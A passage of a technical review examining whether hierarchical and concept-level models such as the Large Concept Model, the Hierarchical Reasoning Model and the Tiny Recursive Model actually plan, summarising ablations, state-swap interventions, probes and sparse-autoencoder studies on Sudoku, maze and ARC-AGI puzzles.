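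Predicting a whole sentence at once may look like planning, but a sentence vector doesn't have to contain any plan for the paragraph. Consider this one:

1. The town's only bridge closed in March.
2. Farmers now drive forty miles to reach the market.
3. The council should pay for a ferry.

Suppose a writer plans a paragraph arguing for a ferry and opens it with "The town's only bridge closed in March." An LCM starting the same paragraph has to predict SONAR's vector for that sentence. SONAR computes the vector from the sentence alone, so it would be the same if the paragraph went on to praise the repair crew or recount the bridge's history. Any information about the ferry in the predicted vector would therefore count as an error.

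Leaving out any earlier text, a sentence-level model works from

p(s₁, s₂, s₃) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂)

which is how an ordinary language model works, with sentences in place of tokens. A paragraph plan z would appear in every factor:

p(s₁, s₂, s₃) = Σ_z p(z) · p(s₁ | z) · p(s₂ | s₁, z) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, z)

Changing z from "argue for a ferry" to "explain how farmers are coping" might not affect the first two sentences but should change the third. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) make a similar distinction in their survey, *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*. They use "plan-then-generate" only for models that create a global plan before writing, and they list the LCM under latent reasoning.

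SONAR-LLM's training doesn't encourage the model to put a plan for the paragraph in its sentence vectors either. When the model learns to predict the second sentence, it is given the true vector of the first sentence rather than the one it predicted, so the predicted vector affects only the loss for the first sentence.

The transformer that predicts the vectors may still plan ahead by pre-caching, which means storing information for later sentences in its hidden layers. A plan stored this way would be as hard to find as one in an ordinary transformer. Decoding the output vector shows only the sentence the model is about to write.

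The sentence vectors would at least be easy to edit. A researcher could replace a predicted vector with the encoding of any sentence and see how the model continues. If the second sentence of the example became "A private ferry began running in April," a coherent writer would no longer ask the council to pay for one. Barrault and colleagues list easier editing by users among the advantages of their design. Their experiment with altered vectors used random noise and looked at the decoded sentence, so it measures the decoder's robustness, not how a change in content affects later sentences.

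### Shorter chunks

Other models use units smaller than a sentence. In ConceptLM, described in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), a "concept" module works on a sequence shortened by a fixed factor. ConceptLM's advantage over a baseline model grew as the training texts lengthened from 512 to 2,048 tokens. The researchers attribute this to the shorter sequence letting the module use its computation for distant connections instead of neighboring tokens. In a separate comparison, adding two, six and ten concept layers raised the average benchmark score by only 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 points, so more computation at the concept level did not reliably help.

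H-Net (2025) lets the model learn where chunks begin and end. An outer network handles individual bytes, and an inner network handles the chunks. Learned boundaries may give more natural units than a fixed length or a rule for splitting sentences. But they don't turn a chunk into a plan, because the inner network can work by predicting one chunk at a time.

Both designs may handle long texts more efficiently, but their units would be harder to read than the LCM's. A SONAR vector decodes into a complete sentence that a person can check, whereas a chunk of a few tokens or bytes may be only part of a phrase, and its meaning depends on the surrounding text.

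### A vector for the whole paragraph

Barrault and colleagues also tried adding explicit plans, apparently because they recognized that sentence vectors weren't enough. They split training texts into paragraphs and had Llama 3.1 8B write a short description of each paragraph's topic, which SONAR turned into a vector. The LCM learned to predict two extra kinds of vector, one that marks the end of a paragraph and one that serves as a plan by describing what should come next. It wrote the following sentences with access to both the plan and the earlier text.

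This is much closer to a plan in the sense used here. In the bridge example, the vector might decode to "the case for a ferry" before the model writes any of the three sentences. An inspector could read it with the same decoder that writes the text and learn about a whole paragraph in advance. But this is the loose form of the split, so the model can ignore the plan.

Llama 3.1 8B graded the coherence of the finished texts from 0 to 5, and the average was 2.82 with plans and 2.74 without. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the spread of the scores, which was 0.62 with plans and 0.70 without. Llama had also written the topic descriptions, so its grades may have been biased toward texts organized in its own way, and they agreed only moderately with human grades. The model without plans also had no paragraph markers, so some of the gain may have come from marking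 where paragraphs end.

The researchers call this an initial experiment and would prefer a separate planning model whose plans can span several vectors. They did not report swapping one plan for another, so it is unclear whether the sentences followed the plans.

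## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and what its hierarchy adds

Unlike the Large Concept Model, which could write with or without its paragraph plans, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a planner as part of its basic design. Sapient Intelligence, a research company in Singapore, released HRM in June 2025. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a high-level module for "slow, abstract planning" and a low-level module for fast, detailed computation, an arrangement inspired by brain regions that work at different speeds. HRM has only 27 million parameters and solves puzzles on grids instead of writing text. It trains in hours, so other researchers could quickly remove the planner and see what changed.

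### Two states that update at different speeds

An input layer first turns the puzzle into a set of vectors, x, with one for each cell of the grid. Each module is a four-layer transformer with its own latent state, z_L for the low-level module and z_H for the high-level one. At step i, the modules compute

z_L(i) = f_L(z_L(i−1) + z_H(i−1) + x)

z_H(i) = f_H(z_H(i−1) + z_L(i)) if i is a multiple of T, and z_H(i−1) otherwise

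where T is the number of low-level steps in a cycle. The main experiments used two cycles of two low-level steps, which makes six updates:

1. z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)
2. z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)
3. z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L)
4. z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)
5. z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)
6. z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L)

An output layer then computes an answer for every cell from z_H. These six updates form one segment. The next segment starts from the final z_L and z_H and works on the same puzzle, for up to 16 segments. A full run has 64 low-level and 32 high-level updates, which pass the data through 384 layers in total, although the two modules contain only eight.

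HRM's order of planning and execution is unusual. Its low-level module receives the puzzle and the answer comes straight from the high-level state, whereas in PLaT the planner receives the question and a separate decoder produces the answer. HRM's high-level module never receives the puzzle input x, so all its information about the puzzle must come through the low-level state z_L. The high-level state z_H could still hold a plan that guides the low-level module during the next cycle, but the equations don't require it to hold a plan rather than a draft of the answer.

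### Training and stopping

Deep supervision trains the model by comparing its answer with the correct one after every segment and adjusting the weights each time. Each segment starts from the previous segment's states, and the model learns to get closer to the solution from there.

The usual way to calculate how each weight contributed to the error is to trace the error back through every step, which requires storing every intermediate state. HRM traces it only through the last low-level update and the last high-level update of a segment, and treats the four earlier updates as fixed. This one-step gradient needs the same amount of memory regardless of the number of steps.

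The justification assumes that the state has settled at a fixed point, z* = F(z*), where another round of updates would leave it unchanged. If θ stands for the weights and J for the matrix that describes how a small change in the state affects the next state, then

∂z*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ

(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + J³ + …

The one-step gradient keeps only the first term, I. It is a good approximation if small changes to the state die out quickly.

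Guan Wang and colleagues also use settling to explain why HRM needs two speeds. In an ordinary recurrent network, the updates shrink as the state settles, so later steps do very little. In HRM, the low-level state is supposed to settle during each cycle, then start moving again when the high-level update gives it a new target. They call this "hierarchical convergence". Their plots show the low-level updates shrinking within each cycle and growing sharply after each high-level update.

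In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) doubts that HRM reaches a fixed point. The plots come from a version with seven cycles of seven steps, while every reported score comes from two cycles of two steps. Even in the longer version, the high-level updates stayed well above zero. The plots show that the two states change at different rates, but they don't justify the gradient shortcut at the settings used for the reported scores.

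Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) suggest in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that HRM learns to go directly from an unfinished state to the finished answer, much as a diffusion model learns to remove noise. This account doesn't require a fixed point, and it could explain why a well-trained HRM needs as few as two to four segments to solve a Sudoku.

HRM also learns when to stop. After each segment, a small output layer takes z_H and estimates the value of halting and of continuing. The target for halting is 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the target for continuing is normally the larger of the two estimates after the next segment. If the halting estimate is higher, training moves on to another puzzle, though sometimes only after a random minimum number of segments. On hard Sudoku puzzles, halting early reduced the average to fewer than two segments per puzzle. The released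 test code mostly ignores the halting signal and runs all 16 segments. Ge and colleagues found that using the signal at test time didn't improve accuracy, and that running the maximum number of segments worked best.

### The headline scores

The designers tested HRM on three kinds of puzzle, and an answer counts only if the whole grid is right. Sudoku-Extreme contains puzzles on which a good solver program has to backtrack 22 times on average. Maze-Hard asks for the shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze. ARC-AGI tasks show two or three pairs of colored grids that follow an unstated rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid within two attempts. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of ARC-AGI-1. The table shows the accuracy percentages that Jolicoeur-Martineau lists.

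| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM (27M parameters) | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| Plain transformer (27M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |

HRM trained on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle, with no pretraining on text, so these results were striking in mid-2025. The paper's abstract calls the Sudoku performance "nearly perfect", but that fits a separate experiment with 3.8 million training puzzles, not the one with 1,000.

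The comparison with the plain transformer also can't isolate the effect of the hierarchy. The paper attributes HRM's advantage on ARC-AGI-1 to the hierarchical modules and the adaptive number of segments together, so measuring the effect of each required separate tests.

### ARC Prize's experiments

ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the benchmark, ran that test in August 2025. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* first reports scores on tasks that the foundation keeps hidden from developers. HRM solved 32% of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% of 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks. ARC Prize considered the first result impressive for such a small model but saw no meaningful progress in the second. The drop from about 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks to 32% on the hidden ones was fairly large, but a model that had merely overfitted to the public tasks would probably have fallen to 10% or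 less.

The foundation then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. With no tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM on the public tasks. The loop of segments mattered much more. Allowing two segments in training instead of one raised accuracy by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it.

Most of this benefit came from using the loop during training rather than during testing. A model trained with up to 16 segments but tested with just one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one. Training the network to refine its answers repeatedly apparently improved its first answer too. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a planner directs a long search while the model solves the puzzle.

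HRM consistently beat the plain transformer whenever there was more than one segment. That advantage might reflect the hierarchy, but HRM also did more computation. Each of its segments makes six updates of four layers each, so the data passes through 24 layers. A transformer with the same number of parameters, like the one in Guan Wang and colleagues' comparison, has eight layers, so it does about a third of the computation.

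ARC Prize suggests that HRM's extra computation may explain part of the gap between it and the plain transformer, and its other measurements give this mixed support. The gap narrowed as the number of segments grew, as expected if extra computation brings diminishing returns. However, giving HRM more high-level or low-level steps per segment lowered its score, so more computation doesn't always help on these tasks. A fairer comparison would run the plain transformer three times per segment. No one has done this yet, and on current evidence the hierarchy may add a few points at most.

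### A label for every puzzle

ARC Prize also found that HRM never receives a task's example pairs when it solves the test grid. It receives one grid and a task identifier, and has to produce the matching output grid. Each task has its own identifier, as does each rotated, flipped or recolored copy. HRM learns a vector for each identifier and adds it to the input.

HRM can't attempt a task whose identifier it has never trained on, so its training has to include the example pairs from the test tasks, though not the test answers. When ARC Prize trained HRM on only the 400 evaluation tasks, without the other 560, accuracy fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of HRM's performance came from training on each task's own examples, and relatively little from skills it had learned elsewhere.

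The part of an ARC task most like a plan is its rule, such as "fill every enclosed shape with yellow". HRM learns the rule during training and stores it in its weights and in the identifier's vector, so neither module has to infer it from examples while solving the test grid. A researcher who studied only z_H and z_L might find how the model applies the rule but miss where it came from.

### HRM without its high-level module

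Ge and colleagues removed the planner by deleting the high-level module and its state. They doubled the low-level module to eight layers and updated its single state once per segment. The result is a plain transformer inside HRM's training loop. It did as well as the original or slightly better, and it finished in 1 hour 48 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 4 hours 21 minutes for HRM.

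This experiment reverses the imbalance in computation, with the model without a planner using less and being no less accurate. The study is small, and the caption of the figure with this result doesn't name the puzzle. But the result agrees with ARC Prize's main finding, and the two teams worked independently. If the high-level module is essential to strategy, a model without it should have been much less accurate in at least one of these comparisons.

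### One network for both jobs

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, kept the two states but dropped the idea that they form a hierarchy. In her view, z_H is the current answer and z_L is the intermediate reasoning used to produce the next answer. When she applied the output layer to both states in a Sudoku example, only z_H gave the solution.

Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) renames the states y, for the answer, and z, for the working. One two-layer network, f, updates both:

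z ← f(x + y + z), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

The network's job depends on whether its input includes x. TRM repeats this round three times per segment and backpropagates the error through the whole last round, so it doesn't need the fixed-point argument. It also simplifies the halting signal to a single estimate of whether the answer is correct.

TRM scored 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, 85.3% on Maze-Hard, 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, with 5 to 7 million parameters. The Sudoku score comes from a version that replaces attention with a simpler layer. That version failed on every maze. The version with attention scored 74.7% on Sudoku-Extreme. The next table shows how changing one feature at a time affected the best Sudoku version.

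| Version | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for y and z | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| HRM's one-step gradient | 56.5% |
| HRM, for comparison | 55.0% |

Using separate networks for the two jobs made the model worse, even though the amount of computation stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence against HRM's division into specialized modules. However, the result may reflect the small datasets more than anything about planning, because separate networks double the number of parameters and Jolicoeur-Martineau found that larger models overfitted.

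Separate states did help TRM. With only one, the network has to store its draft answer and its working in the same vectors, and accuracy fell by 15.5 points. Ge and colleagues' model also had one state, yet it matched HRM. A possible explanation is that HRM, trained with the one-step gradient, didn't learn to use its second state well. Training TRM with that gradient was enough on its own to remove almost all of its advantage over HRM.

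TRM's extra computation per segment doesn't explain its lead over the standard HRM. A shorter version of TRM that passed the data through 20 layers per segment scored 81.9%, while HRM scored 55.0% with 24. HRM improved to 61.6% when Jolicoeur-Martineau gave it 48 layers per segment, but further increases added almost nothing.

Later work supports the view that much of TRM's ARC performance comes from outside its recursion. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) examines a trained copy of the model that ARC Prize had used to verify its score. The standard procedure, which makes predictions for 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and takes a vote, gave 40.00% accuracy on the 400 public tasks, compared with 29.25% for a single prediction. With voting, accuracy was already 38.25% after the first of four recursion steps, or 94.4% of its final level.

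TRM also inherited HRM's puzzle identifiers. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the correct identifier with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. They suggest that the identifier works as a key that retrieves a stored program for the task, which the network then runs. They did not look inside the network to check, but the result fits ARC Prize's account of HRM.

Other researchers have raised Sudoku scores without establishing what the hierarchy contributes. In *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026) added training terms that make the model's state settle at a stable point. Their model reached 93.7% on Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million parameters and 85.4% with 260,000. The fixed-point idea, which HRM relied on too loosely, may therefore be useful when training enforces it, whether or not the planner helps.

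Researchers still disagree about what to call the two states. *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) describes TRM's y as capturing a problem's global structure and z its local details. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) calls the same variables a "solution stream" and a "reasoning stream". The equations are essentially identical in both papers, so a reader can't tell from them which description is right.

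### A hierarchy that makes inspection easier

Since HRM's release, general-purpose models have overtaken it on ARC-AGI by a wide margin. HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2, while ARC Prize's *Results* list 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026. The models are hardly comparable in size or training, and ARC Prize (2025) said in its review of that year's competition that it believed leading models had already learned from ARC data. Small recursive networks are still useful, and the winning entry in the 2025 competition, which scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 under strict limits on computing, included parts based on TRM. But a high score no longer requires a hierarchy of this kind, so a designer would need another reason to choose one.

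Accuracy measures only the final grid, so a model with a planner could score the same as a plain transformer and still be preferable because its plan is in a known place, where it may be easier to inspect. HRM offers something like this. The output layer can turn the high-level state, z_H, into a complete grid after every high-level update, so a person can watch the draft answer change. In a model with one state, the draft and the intermediate work would be mixed together.

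Some evidence also suggests that training makes HRM's two states different in kind. Guan Wang and colleagues measured roughly how many dimensions each state uses while solving Sudoku puzzles. In the trained model, z_H used about 90 and z_L about 30, while in an untrained copy both used about 41. They compare this to the difference between higher and lower areas of the mouse brain, and acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. Since z_H uses about three times as many dimensions as z_L, it looks more like a draft of all 81 cells than a short, abstract plan.

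If so, an inspector can read HRM's proposed answer but not the reasoning they need to understand it, which stays in z_L and doesn't decode into a grid. z_H may also carry instructions that the low-level module follows. Testing this would require experiments that change one state and track how the other changes afterward.

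## What the two modules of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model do

The two accounts of HRM predict different results from changing its high-level state, z_H. If z_H holds a strategy that the low-level state, z_L, carries out, as HRM's designers propose, then changing z_H should redirect the search. If z_H is the current answer and z_L the working behind it, as Jolicoeur-Martineau argues, then replacing z_H with one from another puzzle should make the network output that puzzle's answer. Three studies from 2026 examined trained networks in enough detail to compare these predictions, and two of them altered z_H and z_L separately.

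### The designers' evidence

To see how a solution develops inside HRM, Guan Wang and colleagues passed both states through the high-level module once more at each step and decoded the result into a grid. On a maze, HRM seemed to begin with several paths at once, drop the blocked or inefficient ones, and then refine an outline. On a Sudoku, it filled in digits and later took some back, which they compare to a depth-first search. On an ARC task, it changed the grid a little at a time.

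These plots can't show which module does what, because the extra pass combines the two states before decoding. They also cover only a few examples, and the designers say a definitive account of HRM's algorithm is beyond the scope of their paper.

Their other evidence is that the trained z_H uses about three times as many dimensions as z_L, which they measured with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

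Here λ_i is the variance of a state along its i-th principal direction. PR equals n if the variance is spread evenly over n directions, and 1 if it all lies along one direction.

The participation ratio (PR) of the high-level state z_H rose as the model's designers included more Sudoku puzzles, from 10 to 100, while the PR of the low-level state z_L stayed level. They interpret this as the flexible capacity that a planner needs. But the PR of z_H would also rise if z_H stored each puzzle's solution, since every new puzzle adds a new solution.

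### Altering the states on Sudoku

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, altered one state at a time in the released Sudoku and maze models. They switched off early halting and numbered the 16 segments as steps 0 to 15. The table shows the change from an unaltered run in percentage points. Sudoku results are measured by the share of correct cells, and maze results by the share of outputs with a valid path from start to goal.

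| Intervention | Sudoku, z_H | Sudoku, z_L | Maze, z_H | Maze, z_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the state at every step | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zero it at the last step only | −26.0 | −1.0 at worst | −38.5 | −4.5 at worst |
| Freeze it from step 4 onward | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Swap in another puzzle's state at step 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |

On Sudoku, zeroing z_H for a single step lowered accuracy by 6.8 points at step 0, 13.0 at step 12 and 26.0 (about 21 of the 81 cells) at step 15. Zeroing z_L for a single step never lowered it by more than one point. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that z_H gradually builds up the solution. The larger drops at later steps are only weak evidence for this, because the network has fewer steps left to repair the damage, and none after the final step.

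Zeroing either state at every step lowered cell accuracy by the same 19.3 points, to about 62.5%, so this version of the test doesn't single out z_H. A plain transformer reached a similar 60 to 62% in a single pass, so HRM apparently needs both states to benefit from repeated steps. Oddly, zeroing z_H throughout lowered accuracy less than zeroing it once at the end. Perhaps z_L has adapted to a z_H full of digits by the last step, so zeroing z_H then is more disruptive.

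Freezing a state holds it at a value the network produced, which avoids the artificial values that zeroing creates. Freezing z_H near the start lowered the score by 9.1 points, and the drop was smaller the later the freeze began. Freezing z_L made almost no difference at any step. HRM therefore needs a value in z_L, but that value can be out of date, whereas z_H has to keep changing.

The researchers also copied z_H from one step to another within the same puzzle. Moving a later state into step 2 raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, and moving the state from step 10 into the last three steps lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Both changes would be expected if z_H improves over time, but they are tiny.

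Swapping in the z_H of a different puzzle had by far the largest effect. Doing this at the last step reduced accuracy from 78.3% to about 11.6%, roughly what random digits would score. Doing it at step 4 still reduced accuracy by 60.6 points, even though the low-level module kept receiving the correct puzzle for 11 more steps. The output moved toward the constraints of the donor puzzle and overwrote some of the digits printed in the original, which did not happen when z_L was swapped.

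On Sudoku, the model causally uses z_H in a fairly strict sense, because foreign content in z_H produces foreign content in the output. But z_H holds something close to a finished grid, which, unlike a plan, leaves very few decisions for execution. Jolicoeur-Martineau's description of z_H as the current answer fits these results better than the designers' description of it as a planner.

### Altering the states on mazes

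The same swap had a very different effect on mazes. Swapping in z_H from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 0.8 points at step 4 and continued to have little effect until the last step, when it reduced the share by 26 points. Swapping z_L reduced it by 43 to 56 points. The paper's main text reports the z_L drop from step 4 onward, and its appendix reports it for every tested step.

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that z_L carries the route through the maze during the computation, while z_H matters mainly when the output layer reads it. This almost reverses the roles that the modules' names suggest, because the route is the most plan-like thing in any of these tasks and it seems to be in the module meant to handle the details.

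Timing explains part of the difference from Sudoku. At step 0, 24.7% of outputs had a valid path, but 88.7% did after the next update, and the share then leveled off near 93%. Most of the route is in place almost immediately, so freezing either state later changes very little.

Zeroing z_H at every step lowered the share of correct maze cells by less than one point, but it lowered the share of valid paths by 32.5 points. Most cells are walls and open floor that the network only has to copy, so the share of correct cells stays high even though one wrong cell can break a path.

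A mismatched z_L did about ten times as much damage as an empty one, probably because the network can rebuild an empty z_L from the maze and z_H but can't discard wrong information. That information may not be a route, however. The mismatched z_L also encodes the walls of another maze, and the conflict between the two layouts could ruin the path by itself. The experiment measured only whether valid paths disappeared. Checking whether the other maze's route appeared in their place would show whether z_L directs the path.

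### Facts that probes can read

Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes on both states to read facts such as whether a digit clashes with another in its row, or whether a path connects start and goal. Many probes reached about 90% accuracy at the last step. For clashes in a row, column or box, accuracy in z_H rose from about 74% at step 0 to about 88% at step 15. Final accuracy was almost the same in z_L.

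Some of these scores are close to what a constant guess would get. HRM gets about 82% of Sudoku cells right, so always guessing "correct" would score about 82%. The probes trained to predict whether a cell is correct scored 82.5% on z_H and 83.3% on z_L. Similarly, about 93% of final maze outputs contain a valid path, and the probes for path validity scored 95.7% and 92.1%. The share of clashing cells also falls as HRM solves more of the grid, so always guessing "no clash" would score higher at later steps.

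To test whether the network uses what a probe reads, the researchers removed the probe's direction ŵ from the state:

z ← z − (zᵀŵ) ŵ

Removing only the state's component along ŵ means that probe can no longer read the fact. If the network relied on that direction to find clashes, it should have made more mistakes after this removal. On Sudoku and mazes, the effect was close to zero and no larger than that of removing random directions.

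Whether two digits clash depends only on the draft, so a probe may be able to detect a clash from a state that describes the draft well, even if HRM has no step that checks for clashes. The mazes show most clearly the difference between information a probe can read and information the network uses. Probes read facts about the path about equally well from z_H and z_L, but swapping one state is nearly harmless, while swapping the other ruins about half the paths.

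The null result doesn't prove that HRM ignores clashes. When Rodrigues and Kang retrained the same Sudoku probe from different random starts, the directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.71. Several maze probes reached 78 to 85% accuracy on z_H with directions that differed almost completely between runs. The same information is evidently available along many directions, so removing one may not remove it from the network.

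### Sparse-autoencoder features

Rodrigues and Kang also trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features, zeroed the 50 most strongly active, and compared the effect with that of zeroing 50 random ones.

| Task | Top 50 features | 50 random features |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Mazes, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colors | +1.27 | +1.28 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. On Sudoku, removing the top 16 features did more damage than removing 16 random ones (3.08 points against 2.13), but removing the top 32 or 64 did no more damage than removing the same number at random. No feature clearly represented a single constraint. The feature most correlated with clashes within a box (0.41) was almost as correlated with another target (0.40).

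They conclude that HRM spreads its computation across the whole state instead of relying on a few important features, but the data allow a simpler explanation. Of the 2,048 features, 704 were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. A random set of 50 features from the whole dictionary would contain about 44 of these inactive or rarely active ones, so removing the set should have had almost no effect.

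The damage may instead come from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the state. Each intervention replaces the original state with a decoded version, but the researchers compared the outcome with an unaltered run, not with a decoded version that kept every feature. If decoding alone causes a drop of about 3 points, the top and random sets will give similar results regardless of which features matter.

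A further experiment fits this explanation. Rodrigues and Kang trained another HRM with gradients through every update in a segment, to check whether the one-step gradient had prevented distinct features from forming. In that model, removing the top 50 features lowered performance by 29.64 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 29.63. Two such different sets would be unlikely to match so closely if the features themselves caused the drop. A small set of important features may still exist, but it was not found with this dictionary.

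### How far a change spreads

Planning and execution should also differ in their reach across the grid. A plan for a maze concerns the whole route, while a single move concerns neighboring cells. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, turned this into a measurement. They added noise to the vector of one cell, v, and recorded how much the vector of every cell u changed. The locality of v is the share of the total change that stays in its neighborhood N(v):

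A(u, v) = ‖z_noisy[u] − z_clean[u]‖

L(v) = Σ_{u in N(v)} A(u, v) / Σ_u A(u, v)

In a maze, a cell's neighborhood is the cell itself and the cells next to it on the path. In Sudoku, it is the cell's 3-by-3 box, and in ARC, it is the connected single-color object containing the cell. If noise in a Sudoku cell affected all 81 cells equally, 9/81 of the change would stay in the box, so L would be 0.111. The table compares this kind of baseline with the locality of changes within the high-level state during one cycle.

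| Model and task | Baseline | High-level locality |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, mazes | 0.026 | 0.373 |
| HRM, Sudoku | 0.111 | 0.374 |
| HRM, ARC-AGI-2 | 0.384 | 0.619 |
| TRM, mazes | 0.026 | 0.580 |
| TRM, Sudoku | 0.111 | 0.193 |
| TRM, ARC-AGI-1 | 0.314 | 0.754 |

In all six pairs of model and task, changes in the high-level state were at least as local as those in the low-level state. If the high-level state were the global planner, its changes should have spread further. The gap in locality was widest for TRM on mazes, where low-level locality was only 0.032, close to the baseline. For HRM on Sudoku, the two levels were nearly equal.

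Miyanishi and Morimura suggest that the high-level state writes local information, which then spreads over repeated cycles. TRM's results on mazes fit this: locality fell from 0.580 within a cycle to 0.039 from one high-level update to the next. But on Sudoku it rose slightly, from 0.193 to 0.210.

Part of a high locality score may come only from copying. A layer that adds its output to its input passes much of each cell's vector through unchanged, and the neighborhood includes the altered cell itself. For HRM on mazes, the effect within the high-level state was strongest on that cell.

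Other measurements in the same study suggest the opposite for HRM. When the researchers calculated the effects of extremely small changes, a larger share stayed on the same cell for low-level updates than for high-level ones (0.331 against 0.225 on mazes, and 0.289 against 0.205 on Sudoku). On mazes, sparse-autoencoder features were also more local in the low-level state. The researchers give most weight to the noise experiment because it makes a real change to the network instead of an infinitesimal one. That is sensible, but the disagreement makes it hard to say which of HRM's levels is more local. The evidence against a global planner is stronger for TRM, although its two levels share one network.

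The team also tried the method on MTU3D, a much larger model that locates objects in 3D scans of rooms. They altered the features of one object at a time in 30 indoor scenes. Where the visual stage passes its features to the stage that locates objects, 47.9% of the change fell on nearby objects, compared with a baseline of 35.9%. Inside the four layers of the next encoder, the effect of restoring a feature was no more local than the baseline. Attention in those layers still favored nearby objects, so attention patterns alone would have been misleading. The researchers suggest that the gradual spread from local to global depends on recursion, but comparing two small puzzle solvers with one large scene model is weak evidence for that.

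### Reasoning or guessing

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, ignored the division between the modules and treated each segment as one step. They asked whether the network as a whole works systematically toward a solution.

Ren and Liu first gave HRM easy Sudokus with only one row or one cell missing. HRM often found the answer and then changed it to a wrong one, keeping the correct answer only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it never found the missing digit even when only one cell was empty. HRM's training method assumes that the state stops changing once it reaches the solution, but on these puzzles the state frequently kept changing. Ren and Liu attribute this to the training data, which contained only hard puzzles. Adding an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the missing digits filled in, removed the problem and raised accuracy on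 Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

They then followed the error on individual hard puzzles. Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly from one segment to the next. On a single puzzle, it typically dropped a little, stayed flat for many segments, and then either fell abruptly to zero or never reached it. Averaging hides these sudden drops because they happen at different segments on different puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang's freezing and transplant results are also averages, over 1,000 puzzles, so they don't establish that z_H improves gradually on each puzzle.

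During the flat periods, the state often stayed near a false fixed point, a stable state that decodes to a wrong grid. To describe these states, Ren and Liu counted repeated digits:

E = Σ_u Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1)

Here u runs over every row, column and box, and d over the digits 1 to 9. A row with two 5s adds 1 to the total, and a correct grid scores 0. In the example the researchers mapped, E rose slightly on the way from the false fixed point to the true one before falling to zero. A process that only reduced the number of clashes would get stuck at a false fixed point like this one. They say it would be premature to claim that HRM minimizes E.

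If the outcome depends on which stable state the network reaches first, more attempts from different starting points should help, and they did. Ren and Liu renamed the digits to create equivalent versions of each puzzle, ran ten copies of the model saved at different points in training, and took a majority vote among the runs that halted.

| Method | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0% | 74.5% |
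| Vote over equivalent puzzles | 73.2% | 76.7% |
| Vote over saved copies | 64.2% | 92.1% |
| Both kinds of vote | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| Both, plus easier training puzzles | 96.9% | – |

For mazes, the equivalent puzzle swapped the start and the goal. The Sudoku result is more revealing, because a procedure that applied Sudoku's rules would work equally well if all the 3s and 7s were swapped. HRM solved some versions of a puzzle and failed on others, even though it had trained on puzzles with renamed digits.

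Ren and Liu use "guessing" to mean that HRM settles on the first stable state it finds and has no strategy for searching further. The word is slightly misleading, because a hard Sudoku can't be solved by luck, and the network must combine many constraints to reach any correct grid. Settling on the first stable state is hard to reconcile with the depth-first search that HRM's designers saw in their plots. It also counts against the idea that the high-level module directs strategy, since such a module should move the network away from a grid that visibly breaks the rules. Rodrigues and Kang's probes could read clashes from z_H fairly well, so HRM may have this information without using it to move away from such a grid.

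*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) reports that TRM falls into similar traps on several types of puzzle, and that adding random noise to its latent working state at each step helps it escape. Ren and Liu found that altering HRM's state directly usually made the network unstable, so what works for one model may not work for the other. TRM also has an answer state, and *Resample the Answer* (2026) examines whether varying that state instead is a better use of the extra computation.

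### Separate states with changing roles

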